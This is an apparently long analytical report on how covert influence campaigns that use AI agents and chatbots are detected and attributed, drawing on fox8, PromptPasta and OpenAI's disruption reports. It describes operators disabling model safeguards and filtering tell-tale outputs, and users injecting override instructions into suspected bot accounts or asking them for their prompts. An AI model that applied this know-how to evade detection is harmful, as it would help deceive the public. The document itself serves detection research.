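Searching for self-revealing posts misses accounts that never made one. All 1,140 fox8 accounts were among the 9,112 that had used the phrase, so the total leaves out any that linked to the same websites but never posted it. The accounts averaged barely more than one self-revealing tweet each, which suggests that many others in the network could have avoided detection by luck.

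The fox8 accounts' followers give a rough idea of the network's full size. The accounts had 74 followers each on average, about 14 of which were other accounts in the set. If the remaining 60 were all undetected members of the network, and these followed one another in the same way, the network would have had about 6,000 accounts. That is roughly an upper limit, because some of the followers must have been real people or unrelated bots. The true size could be anywhere between the 1,140 accounts in the set and that figure.

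An operator who filters posts for tell-tale phrases won't appear in such a search. Yang and Menczer expected operators to start doing this, and thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg". Networks caught through their slips are therefore a poor guide to how careful operators are in general. OpenAI's 2024 cases are a somewhat fairer sample, since the company could investigate its customers whether or not their posts contained mistakes. Three of the five operations had still made visible ones. But all five used a commercial model whose owner was looking for them, so they may not have been the most careful operations either.

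Refusals are also becoming less likely. About 85 per cent of fox8's self-revealing tweets came from requests that broke OpenAI's rules, and nearly all the rest came from tasks the model could not do, such as opening a tweet. Most operators of the 2026 campaigns on Chinese open-weight models had turned off the safeguards that lead a model to refuse, and an agent that can browse the web can open tweets. If someone ran fox8 today with an unrestricted model and a web browser, almost none of the slips that gave it away would occur.

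### Bad Grammar and PromptPasta

OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes an operation that OpenAI linked to individuals from Russia and named after its faulty English. The operators used OpenAI's models to debug code for posting automatically on Telegram and to generate comments in Russian and English. They published the comments through at least a dozen accounts, and some of them were refusal messages from the model.

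A Telegram user who came across one of these refusals could reasonably conclude that the account was using AI, but could not tell which other accounts the same people ran. OpenAI could link the accounts because it matched comments on Telegram to text that the banned customers had generated. The operators had asked for comments in the voices of invented Americans from both sides of politics, and two personas sometimes took opposite positions under the same post, which would have looked to other readers like an ordinary argument.

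The International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian propaganda group, left a message from the model in the first two tags of an article on its own website. OpenAI's records showed that the group usually generated articles the day before publication but generated the tags immediately before it, so a script was probably adding them. Investigators did not need the slip to identify the publisher, because the website carried the group's name, but it helped to show how the group worked.

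*PromptPasta* (2025), by Alethea, an American company that investigates online manipulation, describes at least 400 accounts on X that mostly praised officials in Donald Trump's second administration. The operator had a language model reword each message, so the replies were similar but not identical. One account posted what looked like a model's error message, apologising for any confusion. Alethea tried several models and got exactly the same message from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini sometimes answered the same prompt normally. The company called the match suggestive but "not conclusive".

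Alethea was right to be cautious. It also showed Gemini the message, and Gemini replied that the text sounded like a Google model's. That reply is almost no evidence, because a language model has no record of what other copies of it have written. The word-for-word match is better evidence, though its strength depends on how often other models produce the same sentence. Even proof that Gemini wrote the message would have linked the account only to one of the most widely used models in the world.

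The error message gave no evidence about the other 399 or so accounts, so Alethea connected them in other ways. Most had opened in batches on dates with no major news event to explain it, some shared profile pictures, and nearly all posted only replies, during weekday office hours. Alethea did not identify the operator.

In a smaller slip, one post ended with "#MAGA" run together with the address of a picture on Twitter. Alethea took this as a sign that the operator had meant to attach an image, but text that software copies from an existing tweet often ends this way. If software copied this post, the address belonged to somebody else's picture, and an investigator could have looked up the original tweet and checked other accounts that had copied from the same unusual source.

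### When an agent loses track of its persona

Several PromptPasta accounts contradicted themselves. One replied favourably to a post about the television host Rachel Maddow and months later dismissed her work as left-wing propaganda. A group of about 140 accounts praised the attorney general, Pam Bondi, for part of 2025 because she had promised to release government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. When the Justice Department announced in July that it would not release a client list, some of the accounts defended the decision, while others, including at least one that had praised Bondi, attacked her.

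Alethea thought the model was reflecting opinion on the wider internet and not following a fixed script. That can happen if the software sends a model only the post it should answer, without the persona's earlier posts. The persona's opinion can then change from one reply to the next.

This is weak evidence of automation and no evidence of a common operator. Many genuine Trump supporters turned on the administration over the Epstein files in the same weeks. Language models can also drift out of character in a long exchange, as other text accumulates and the persona description has less influence. Two agents that use the same model are likely to drift towards the same default manner, even if they have different owners.

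Changes of subject are sometimes more informative. The Israeli firm Stoic ran accounts that posted about Muslims in Canada and then switched to the United States, the Indian election or Histadrut, the Israeli trade union federation. One account tried to establish a personality, commented on Canada and moved on to India within four days. According to OpenAI's report, the network seems to have switched its accounts from one topic to another, which suggests the change was the operator's decision rather than a model error. Very few people will go from posting about Canadian Islamists to posting about an Israeli trade union, so if ten accounts all make that change in the same week, they very probably share an operator.

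Cross-persona leakage is the opposite problem. Here the model knows too much, because the software has given it information that belongs to someone else. This could happen in at least three ways:

- The software loads the wrong persona's file or notes.
- All the personas share one memory store, and a search for relevant notes returns something that happened to another persona.
- The operator asks the model to write posts for several personas at once, and a detail from one ends up in another's post.

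Suppose a persona in Leeds mentions having a daughter at a particular college in Ohio, and a persona in Ohio has a daughter there. If the Ohio persona had already posted about her publicly, the Leeds agent may have read the post and confused it with its own history, so the two accounts could have different owners. An unpublished detail is much stronger evidence. If a real user tells the Ohio persona something in a private message and the Leeds persona later mentions it, a connection is very hard to deny. But only that user, or a platform with access to the messages, could notice.

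Even then, the accounts may not share an operator. Several customers can run their agents through the same service, as with the workspaces on the "Viktor" platform. If a fault in such a service gave one customer's notes to another customer's agent, two unrelated operators would look like one. An investigator who finds a leak should therefore look for a second leak in a different part of the set-up, or check who holds the accounts with the service.

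To give a leak a likelihood ratio, an investigator needs to know how often such leaks happen. Alethea gives examples of contradictions but no rate, and OpenAI's case studies don't give one. Leaks could be very rare and still be useful. If, for illustration, 300 personas each posted 20 times a day and one post in 10,000 contained a leak, the network would produce a leak about every two days. Agents might leave more of this evidence than people do because they post far more and don't notice mistakes that would feel wrong to a person. Nobody can read 6,000 posts a day looking for a detail that belongs to another persona, so an investigator would need software to list what each persona claims about its life and compare the lists. The operator could run similar software to catch the leaks before publication.

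### Giving instructions to a suspicious account

Some users test suspected bots by replying with an instruction, such as to forget previous orders and write a pancake recipe. The test can work because a language model receives the persona's description, the operator's instructions and the stranger's reply all as text, and it may follow the stranger's instruction instead of the operator's. It works only if the account's software passes other people's posts to the model. The fox8 accounts' software evidently did, since some of the apologies they posted were about tweets the model couldn't open to answer.

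An account that posts a recipe when told to is probably using a language model, but people also play along as a joke. Suppose that 30 per cent of agent-run accounts follow such an instruction and 1 per cent of people pretend to. If one account in 20 is agent-run, nearly 40 per cent of the accounts that follow it will belong to people. A harder request is a better test, because hardly anyone can write a competent sonnet about drainage in 15 seconds, although a person with a chatbot open in another window might come close.

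If an account doesn't obey the instruction, that is very weak evidence that a human runs it. With the same invented figures, 70 per cent of agents and 99 per cent of people would not obey, so the likelihood ratio for automation is about 0.7. An automated account may not obey because its software doesn't read replies, because an employee approves each post, or because the model is good at recognising instructions that don't come from its operator.

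The test does even less to show who owns an account. Suppose an investigator already thinks two accounts are agent-run, and both obey. If one operator runs both on the same software, they will tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that both obey is about 30 per cent. If they are unrelated, the chance is 30 per cent of 30 per cent, or 9 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a common operator is therefore only about 3, and it would be lower still if unrelated operators tend to use the same few models. Similar recipes add little evidence, because a popular model gives similar answers to all its users.

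An agent might also publish its instructions when someone asks for them, which could link its account to others that publish the same instructions. If two accounts in the "Deadshot" campaign had published the campaign's mission statement, an outsider could have connected them without seeing Anthropic's records.

A model asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones if it has none or won't reveal them. An investigator can check by asking again on another day, or by using a different profile to ask a second suspected account. Invented instructions will usually change, while real ones should produce long stretches of identical wording. The investigator has to compare the answers before the text becomes widely known, because after that anyone can copy it. Asking also alerts the operator and changes what the account writes next, so the investigator should save all the account's earlier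 posts before asking anything.

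## Writing style and the fingerprints of language models

Most personas never publish an obvious mistake, but every persona that posts text gives investigators a writing sample. Stylometry is the statistical comparison of writing style to judge whether texts have the same author. Someone who writes for ten personas may carry habits they rarely notice into all of them. Sockpuppets are multiple accounts that one person secretly runs. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) describes an editor called Inanna who was accused of also running the account Altau. Both accounts left out the space after full stops.

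### From habits to a decision

A stylometric comparison usually goes like this:

1. Count features that reflect a writer's habits more than the subject. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" appear in texts about anything, and people seldom choose them deliberately. The same goes for punctuation. Sequences of two to four characters pick up spelling, word endings and quirks like the missing space.
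2. Turn the counts for each text into a row of numbers and measure the distance between the rows. A common choice is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity that researchers use to compare accounts' apps and links.
3. Measure the same distance for many pairs of texts with known authors, some by one person and some by two.
4. See which group the disputed pair resembles, and how closely.

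Newer systems replace the counting with a neural network. LUAR, used in several of the experiments below, was trained on millions of Reddit posts to place texts by the same author close together.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, calibrated LUAR on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. They compared 2,144 pairs of reviews by one person with 2,144 pairs by different people. The average distance was 0.20 for the same author and 0.37 for different authors, and a threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best. If the distances in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, which fits the reported figures well, one can estimate what a particular distance is worth as evidence:

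| Distance between two reviews | Approximate likelihood ratio for one author |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 18 |
| 0.265 (the threshold) | 2 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 |

A verdict of "same author" hides these differences, since distances of 0.15 and 0.26 both count as matches. Under the same assumption, about 83 per cent of same-author pairs and 7 per cent of different-author pairs fall below the threshold. Searching 10,000 unrelated accounts would therefore produce nearly 700 false matches, even with 700 words from each account.

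### Short posts and sockpuppets

Most posts are much shorter than that. In *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual test, the lowest error rate for deciding whether two texts had the same author was 10.4 per cent on short documents and 4.8 per cent on the longest. Finding an author's other texts in a collection was much harder. The best system had a correct match among its first five suggestions for 19 per cent of short documents and 54 per cent of the longest.

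*Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested whether software could use a person's earlier tweets to tell if they had written a given tweet. GPT-4 did best, ahead of a classical method that was right 73 per cent of the time and BERT, an older language model, at 51 per cent. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) found that reviews of 50 to 60 characters held too few clues about their authors, and proposed combining several posts.

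Bundling several posts from each account can help a great deal. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) used LUAR, an authorship model, to judge whether two samples of blog posts had the same author. LUAR scored 0.76 when each sample was one post and 0.96 when each was five, where 0.5 is chance. But bundling assumes that each account has one writer. If two employees share a persona across shifts, the combined sample will resemble neither of them.

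Wikipedia provides a realistic test because its administrators investigate sockpuppets and publish the results. An early system used 239 linguistic features and was right 68 per cent of the time, according to *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019). Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, trained a model on thousands of past investigations so that it could adapt quickly to a new one. For each new case, they gave it the edit summaries of the sockpuppet group's most active account and used it to pick out edits by the group's other accounts.

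It classified 77.5 per cent of edits correctly, compared with 65.6 per cent for a program that always answered "not a sockpuppet". Of the edits it flagged, 69 per cent came from sockpuppets, but sockpuppets made about a third of all edits in the data. The results imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one innocent edit in six. If only one edit in 20 came from a sockpuppet, fewer than a fifth of the edits it flagged would be from sockpuppets. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that it can't replace human investigators. They also point out that some editors have good reasons for using several accounts, such as staying safe when they edit politically contentious articles.

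Stylometric software can also mistake a shared subject for a shared author. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) tested this by shuffling the words of each message, which destroys most of the style but keeps the subject. LUAR's accuracy at naming the author fell from 71 to 21 per cent. A general-purpose text model's accuracy fell only from 39 to 36 per cent, so it must have been relying mostly on what people wrote about. A model like that could wrongly link thousands of supporters of one cause because they all write about the same things. As with reposted images, the fair comparison for suspected accounts is with unrelated accounts that argue for the same cause.

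### When a model does the writing

Malik and Awan also measured how much of a writer's style survives when an AI assistant rewrites a message. Choosing among 50 bloggers, LUAR correctly identified the author of 81.5 per cent of original posts. After a small open-weight model rewrote the posts for clarity and professionalism, this fell to 15 per cent, still above the 2 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had nearly as large an effect. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice didn't prevent most of the loss.

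Collecting more posts did not solve the problem. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author from eight original messages, but with rewritten messages its accuracy levelled off at about 50 per cent. That is ten times better than guessing, so the rewritten messages still carried some trace of their authors, though part of it may have been subject matter. An agent-run network would leave less of a trace of its operator, because the operator doesn't write a draft for the model to rewrite.

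When one language model writes for many personas, its habits appear in all of them. Sawant had Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model, write posts in the style of 50 bloggers, in most cases giving it samples or a description of each blogger's style. Sawant then compared the results using LUAR.

| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Posts by two different people | 0.63 |
| Posts by one person | 0.76 |
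| The model's imitations and the real bloggers' posts | about 0.50 |
| The model's imitations of two different people | 0.86 |

A test calibrated on human writing would attribute all 50 imitations to one author. It would do the same with personas that two unrelated operators had created with the same model. It could also link personas written by different models, because texts by Qwen 3 and GLM-4 had an average similarity of 0.75, about the same as two sets of posts by one person. To avoid this mistake, an investigator has to calibrate the test on posts that unrelated people generated with the same model.

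The model's style still varied with its instructions. When Sawant compared the imitations only with one another, LUAR identified which blogger the model was imitating quite reliably, with a score of 0.92. A long campaign file given to every persona might similarly give their writing a shared style that links them, but the experiment did not test this.

Models have generally been poor at imitating particular people. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six models writing samples from more than 400 ordinary people. The models came fairly close on news articles and emails but did badly on blogs and forums, which are closer to social media posts. Gupta and Ishihara repeated the exercise with models available in January 2026, using 100 reviewers with very consistent styles. They counted an imitation as successful if it fell within the 0.265 threshold.

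Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5 per cent. The two GPT-5.2 models and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini succeeded largely by copying. Under each of the two prompts, about 700 sentences in its reviews matched the samples exactly, compared with 58 exact matches between reviews by the real authors. If a persona copies like this, an investigator can search for its sentences and may find the person whose posts the operator used as samples.

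These results come from simple prompts. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found the same for GPT-4o, but Gupta and Ishihara cite an experiment in which up to 78 per cent of more elaborate impersonations succeeded. Newer models may also be better at impersonation. An operator rarely needs to imitate a real person, since a persona only has to sound different from the operator's other personas.

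### How recognisable a model is

If the operator's style is gone, an investigator can still try to identify which model wrote the posts. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise which of eight models, each from a different family, had written a text. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent after the researchers had another model paraphrase the texts and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters. With only 50 words of this altered text, accuracy was between 22 and 27 per cent.

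Formatting accounts for some of this success. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which software told five chat systems apart with 97 per cent accuracy, and with 73 per cent accuracy from formatting alone. Replies on X have no headings or bulleted lists, so those cues are missing there. Accuracy also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues' software recognised the model in 95 per cent of texts that argued a point or gave advice, but in only 36 per cent of rewriting tasks, where the source text leaves the model less freedom. A persona that argues from scratch may therefore be easier to trace to a model than one that rewords the operator's talking points.

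The software also assumed that one of the eight models had written the text. An investigator can't be sure of that, and the software would still assign one of the eight labels to text from any other model.

Even a correct identification of the model is weak evidence of who runs an account. Suppose an investigator knows that one persona runs on a certain model, and that 30 per cent of unrelated accounts that post AI text use it too. If the operator uses one model for everything, their second persona is certain to match. An unrelated account matches 30 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. That is the maximum, because some operators use several models and the software makes mistakes. The table shows the effect of the software's mistakes, assuming they are spread evenly across the other seven models.

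| How often the software names the right model | Ratio if 30% of unrelated accounts use the model | Ratio if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.3 | 100 |
| 81% (original text) | 3.1 | 24 |
| 56% (paraphrased and cleaned up) | 2.6 | 8 |
| 25% (50 words of that text) | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Use of the same rare model would be good evidence that accounts share an operator if investigators could identify the model reliably, but this evidence loses most of its value when posts are short. Operators who want a model without safeguards also probably choose from a short list, so a model that few other people use may be common among them.

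An operator's privately modified model could be more distinctive. Modarres and colleagues adapted two open-weight models to solve mathematics problems, and the more strongly they applied the changes, the easier it was to tell the adapted models from the originals. But an investigator would need samples from the modified model for comparison, and other operators may have downloaded the same model.

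### Different models, similar answers

Similar posts don't necessarily come from the same model either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

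Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. Among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, they found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison implied. Nobody has yet compared the models with people answering the same requests.

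If 40 accounts reply to one minister's post with similar praise, comparing them with random posts will make them look coordinated even if they aren't. Investigators should compare them with other replies to the same post, preferably including AI-written ones from unconnected users. If the accounts share a whole sentence, investigators can give the likely prompt to a few popular models many times and count how often that sentence appears.

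### The International Burke Institute

An operator still has to decide what to ask for, whom to target and which material to reuse, and those choices can remain visible even when the model removes every trace of the operator's own language. The International Burke Institute, the fake think tank whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta removed, is an example. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for comments, mostly in English, to post on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian.

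They took less care with the institute's website, whose articles did not come from OpenAI's models. One article about Germany called the former government of social democrats, liberals and greens "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be unlikely to use that word, so OpenAI concluded that the article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language. Another passage calls Germany "she", as a literal translation from Russian would, but some English writers do that too.

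Jessica Brandt wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) that the operation promoted the institute without the language mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. That may be true of its social media posts, but its Telegram channel "American Observer", for which one of the ChatGPT users had made a profile picture, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Investigators who read only the AI-written comments would have missed that phrase, which was the best language evidence.

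The translation error suggests that the author spoke a Slavic language, but millions of people do, so it can't identify the author. Other traces linked the accounts better. Many personas did little except post the institute's articles, and the institute had invented a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Before the index became widely known, few unrelated accounts would have cited it. Several Telegram channels aimed at different countries also shared the institute's posts. OpenAI had stronger evidence linking some of these channels, because one user had generated logos for a dozen of them and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

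Copied material can also link accounts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website and found 34 elsewhere online, some under other authors' names. The site credited one article, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. If a second website published the same article under the same wrong name, it would almost certainly have copied the first or used the same source. Dates and archived copies might show which happened.

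OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings in an unsigned statement. According to Brandt, the statement did not address UNICEF's denial of the website's claim that the two were partners.

### Linking accounts by what people reveal

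Language models can also help investigators find such traces. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, linked accounts mainly by what people wrote about themselves. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads an account's posts and summarises revealing details, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software searches thousands of other accounts for the most similar summaries.
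3. A stronger model compares the leading candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The researchers rank the matches by confidence and keep only those above a chosen level.

They measured precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of linkable accounts that the method links correctly. To know which matches were correct, they either took people who had publicly linked their own profiles and removed the names and links, or split one person's posts into two artificial accounts. The table shows recall at 99 per cent precision.

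| Test | Candidate accounts | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum | about 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' posts in different film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

People who revealed more were easier to link. At 90 per cent precision, the method linked 3 per cent of film fans who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a separate test, AI agents searched the web for the people behind 338 Hacker News profiles and correctly named 226, for one to four dollars each. Lermen and colleagues accept that people who once linked their profiles publicly are probably easier to find than most anonymous users.

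They also report that the method would still link about 9 per cent of linkable accounts at 90 per cent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This claim goes well beyond the evidence. To reach that precision, the method could make only about one false match per million accounts that have no true match, and the experiment included just 5,000 such accounts. Even if it made no false matches among those 5,000, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000. At that rate, only one or two in every hundred proposed matches would be correct. Matches are this rare when an investigator searches a whole platform for an operator's other accounts.

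The researchers tested the method on real people, and fake personas would probably be harder to link. A real person has the same job and home town to mention on both accounts, but an operator can give each persona a different life, so the method could classify two of the same operator's personas as different people. It might work better on an operator's own account, or on cross-persona leakage, since its first step already lists the claimed details that an investigator needs to compare.

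Honest anonymous users are more exposed because the details they post are true. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use the method to identify dissidents and journalists, and that stalkers could use it to find their victims. Having an AI assistant rewrite a message can disguise the author's style, but the message will still mention the employer, illness or small town that identifies them. Even at 99 per cent precision, one in every hundred people named would be the wrong person. The researchers did not publish their code or data. They suggest that platforms limit bulk access to users' posts, which would also make it harder for outside researchers to find fake accounts.

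## Evidence in the logs of AI companies

Investigators who have only public posts must infer that the same person was behind two of them, but an AI company may have the request in which that person asked for both. Its logs also show when customers connect, what language they write in and what else they ask for, and sometimes contain the orders that led to the posts.

### What a vendor can see

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook Pages posed as Argentine news outlets, but Facebook's public information listed managers in Pakistan, Uruguay and Armenia for several of them. Foreign managers are unusual for a local news outlet, but their locations don't show who was working for whom.

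In ChatGPT's logs, OpenAI found that a user in Pakistan had asked the model to help carry out someone else's instructions, which demanded 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking user had asked for an English translation of other instructions, apparently meant for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. OpenAI could so see people at both ends of the chain of command, and it tied the Pakistani activity to a for-hire actor.

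The operators' other work also hinted at the sponsor. Some of the Russian-speaking users had ChatGPT write promotional material for women's groups that mentioned shamanism and yoga. Press reports have described both as recruitment themes of Rudnev's alleged cult. OpenAI couldn't confirm what the groups were, but the promotional material is still a better lead than the campaign's posts, which any sympathiser could have commissioned.

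In another case, OpenAI (2025) found that the people behind a Russian operation called "Stop News" also generated adverts for unlicensed gambling and promotional material for apparently commercial companies in Russia. OpenAI considered this mix consistent with a firm that runs covert campaigns for hire alongside ordinary advertising. A freelancer with several customers would leave much the same records, and in either case the client for the political content is still unknown.

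AI companies can sometimes see a motive too. One ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote pro-Russian articles for African news sites and pasted in Russian-language edits from a manager. The user explained that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Readers of the article could not have known about the manager or the motive.

But one customer account doesn't always mean one operator. A company that sells a writing tool may send all its users' requests to the AI company through one account, so thousands of unrelated people can look like one customer. Stolen access keys can make one operator look like many customers. The fraudster whose 73 Gemini keys Trend Micro discovered could have spread one persona's requests across many uninvolved customers' accounts. Investigators therefore also need to compare the instructions and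 connections behind the requests.

### Matching generated text to public posts

An AI company's investigators can connect a customer to a network by searching the web for distinctive sentences that the model wrote for that customer. OpenAI did this for a group of ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI called the operation "Fish Food". One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

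This is much stronger evidence of a link than six accounts posting the same tweet, because anyone can copy a public tweet. Strangers copying one another would not each end up with a different tweet from the same private batch, so someone with access to the batch must have posted the tweets or passed them on.

This evidence doesn't prove that one operator controlled all six accounts. The ChatGPT user could have run the accounts, sent the tweets to sympathetic account owners or sold the tweets to others. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets reached the accounts, which also seemed to have posted material that its models had not written. X could investigate by comparing the accounts' devices and logins.

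Another document in the logs makes control or payment more likely. The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including running X and Telegram accounts and providing a network of amplifiers. But this was a sales pitch, like GoLaxy's documents, so Rybar may have been offering a network it didn't fully control.

Investigators also need to check which came first, the generated text or the public post. In the Rudnev campaign, a Russian-speaking user edited an article on 26 October 2025 that attacked *Rolling Stone*'s coverage of the case, and the article appeared online the next day. If the article had already been public, the user might just have been a reader who wanted help with it.

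Small edits don't necessarily prevent a match. Someone removed the long dashes from one of the pro-Russian articles before a Ghanaian website published it, which garbled the text, but OpenAI still recognised it. Heavier rewriting would make a match harder to find. Investigators can also miss posts in private groups and posts that a platform has already deleted, so the seventh "Fish Food" tweet may have been posted without OpenAI finding it.

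Short comments are weaker evidence, since a popular model can give unrelated customers the same sentence. A vendor can measure how often this happens by searching its logs for other customers who received that sentence. OpenAI's February and June 2026 reports don't include these counts, which would help readers judge how strong each match is as evidence.

### Reports to the boss

Operators use chatbots for office work, and some of that work describes the operation itself. KPBS (2025) reported that the people behind the "Sneer Review" operation used OpenAI's tools to write a performance review detailing how they had set up and run the operation. Since then, OpenAI has published several cases in which operators' paperwork was among the main evidence.

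#### "Cyber special operations"

The most detailed case involves a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics of the Chinese government. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

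OpenAI's models did not appear to have written the posts, so OpenAI could not match the text and instead checked details in the report against public activity. The report named a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag from late October onwards, carrying memes on the subjects the report had listed. In November, a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions.

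This is good evidence that the user had inside knowledge. Someone who had only noticed the campaign could have copied its hashtag into a report, but would not have asked for help planning it two weeks earlier. Few people would also invent the same awkward phrase independently.

Another match is less convincing on its own. The user described a website that published dissidents' personal details under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That name was the logo of a site that OpenAI had publicly linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. The site was already public, so the user could have known its name even if their colleagues had not built it.

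Many of the larger claims could not be checked. The user wrote of 300 operators in one province and described officers who posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, but OpenAI wrote that it "cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims". In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments. These figures may be more reliable, because an employee trying to impress a superior would have little reason to invent such poor results.

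#### The June 2026 cases

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China. One group, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. It also had ChatGPT polish work reports about keeping its accounts credible and preventing platforms from noticing that they were connected. One report, about Facebook, discussed backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activities separate. The operators thus described their methods to OpenAI, though they may have hidden the connection well from Facebook.

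The operators also used ChatGPT to extract usernames from text and format them for worksheets. The report does not specify whose usernames these were. If they were the operators' own, OpenAI had at least a partial list of the network, but they could also have belonged to people the operators wanted to target.

The "Tech and Tariffs" group, whose X accounts OpenAI connected to a second network, also asked for edits to its work reports. Its other requests gave clues about its employer. Users asked for help assessing the risks from protests, petitioners and police-related incidents, which are typical concerns of China's public security system. One user called the accounts they operated a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood platforms with comments. But a contractor that monitors public opinion for the police might use the same vocabulary.

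#### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two cases from October 2026, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", which show that internal reports can be both useful and misleading.

The "Dark Clark" operators were Russian speakers who worked to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, so matching ChatGPT's output to published posts would have revealed only a small part of their work. The reports described a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, which the operators apparently controlled through a persona called Mia Clark. Its employees in Latin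 America seem not to have known that they were working for Russians.

The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian report of one such school event and Polish coverage that prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI rated the operation 5 out of 6 for impact, the highest rating it has given so far.

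The news coverage confirms that the event took place, but not who caused it. The same operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". An investigator who believed every claim could attribute other people's campaigns to them. The schools' copies of the email would be a better test, since they might contain technical traces or wording that matched the operators' records.

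The "Bogus Bylines" operators prompted ChatGPT mainly in Persian and used seven invented journalists to pitch articles on the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under those names. The operators also had ChatGPT draft internal reports, but these did not lead OpenAI to the people responsible (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

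The table lists OpenAI's conclusions about who was behind each case. The company's February and June reports give no formal confidence levels, so readers have to judge its confidence from words such as "likely".

| Case | Operator | Sponsor | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | Included an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement | Chinese law enforcement, as the evidence "suggests" | Many claims about scale and offline harassment |
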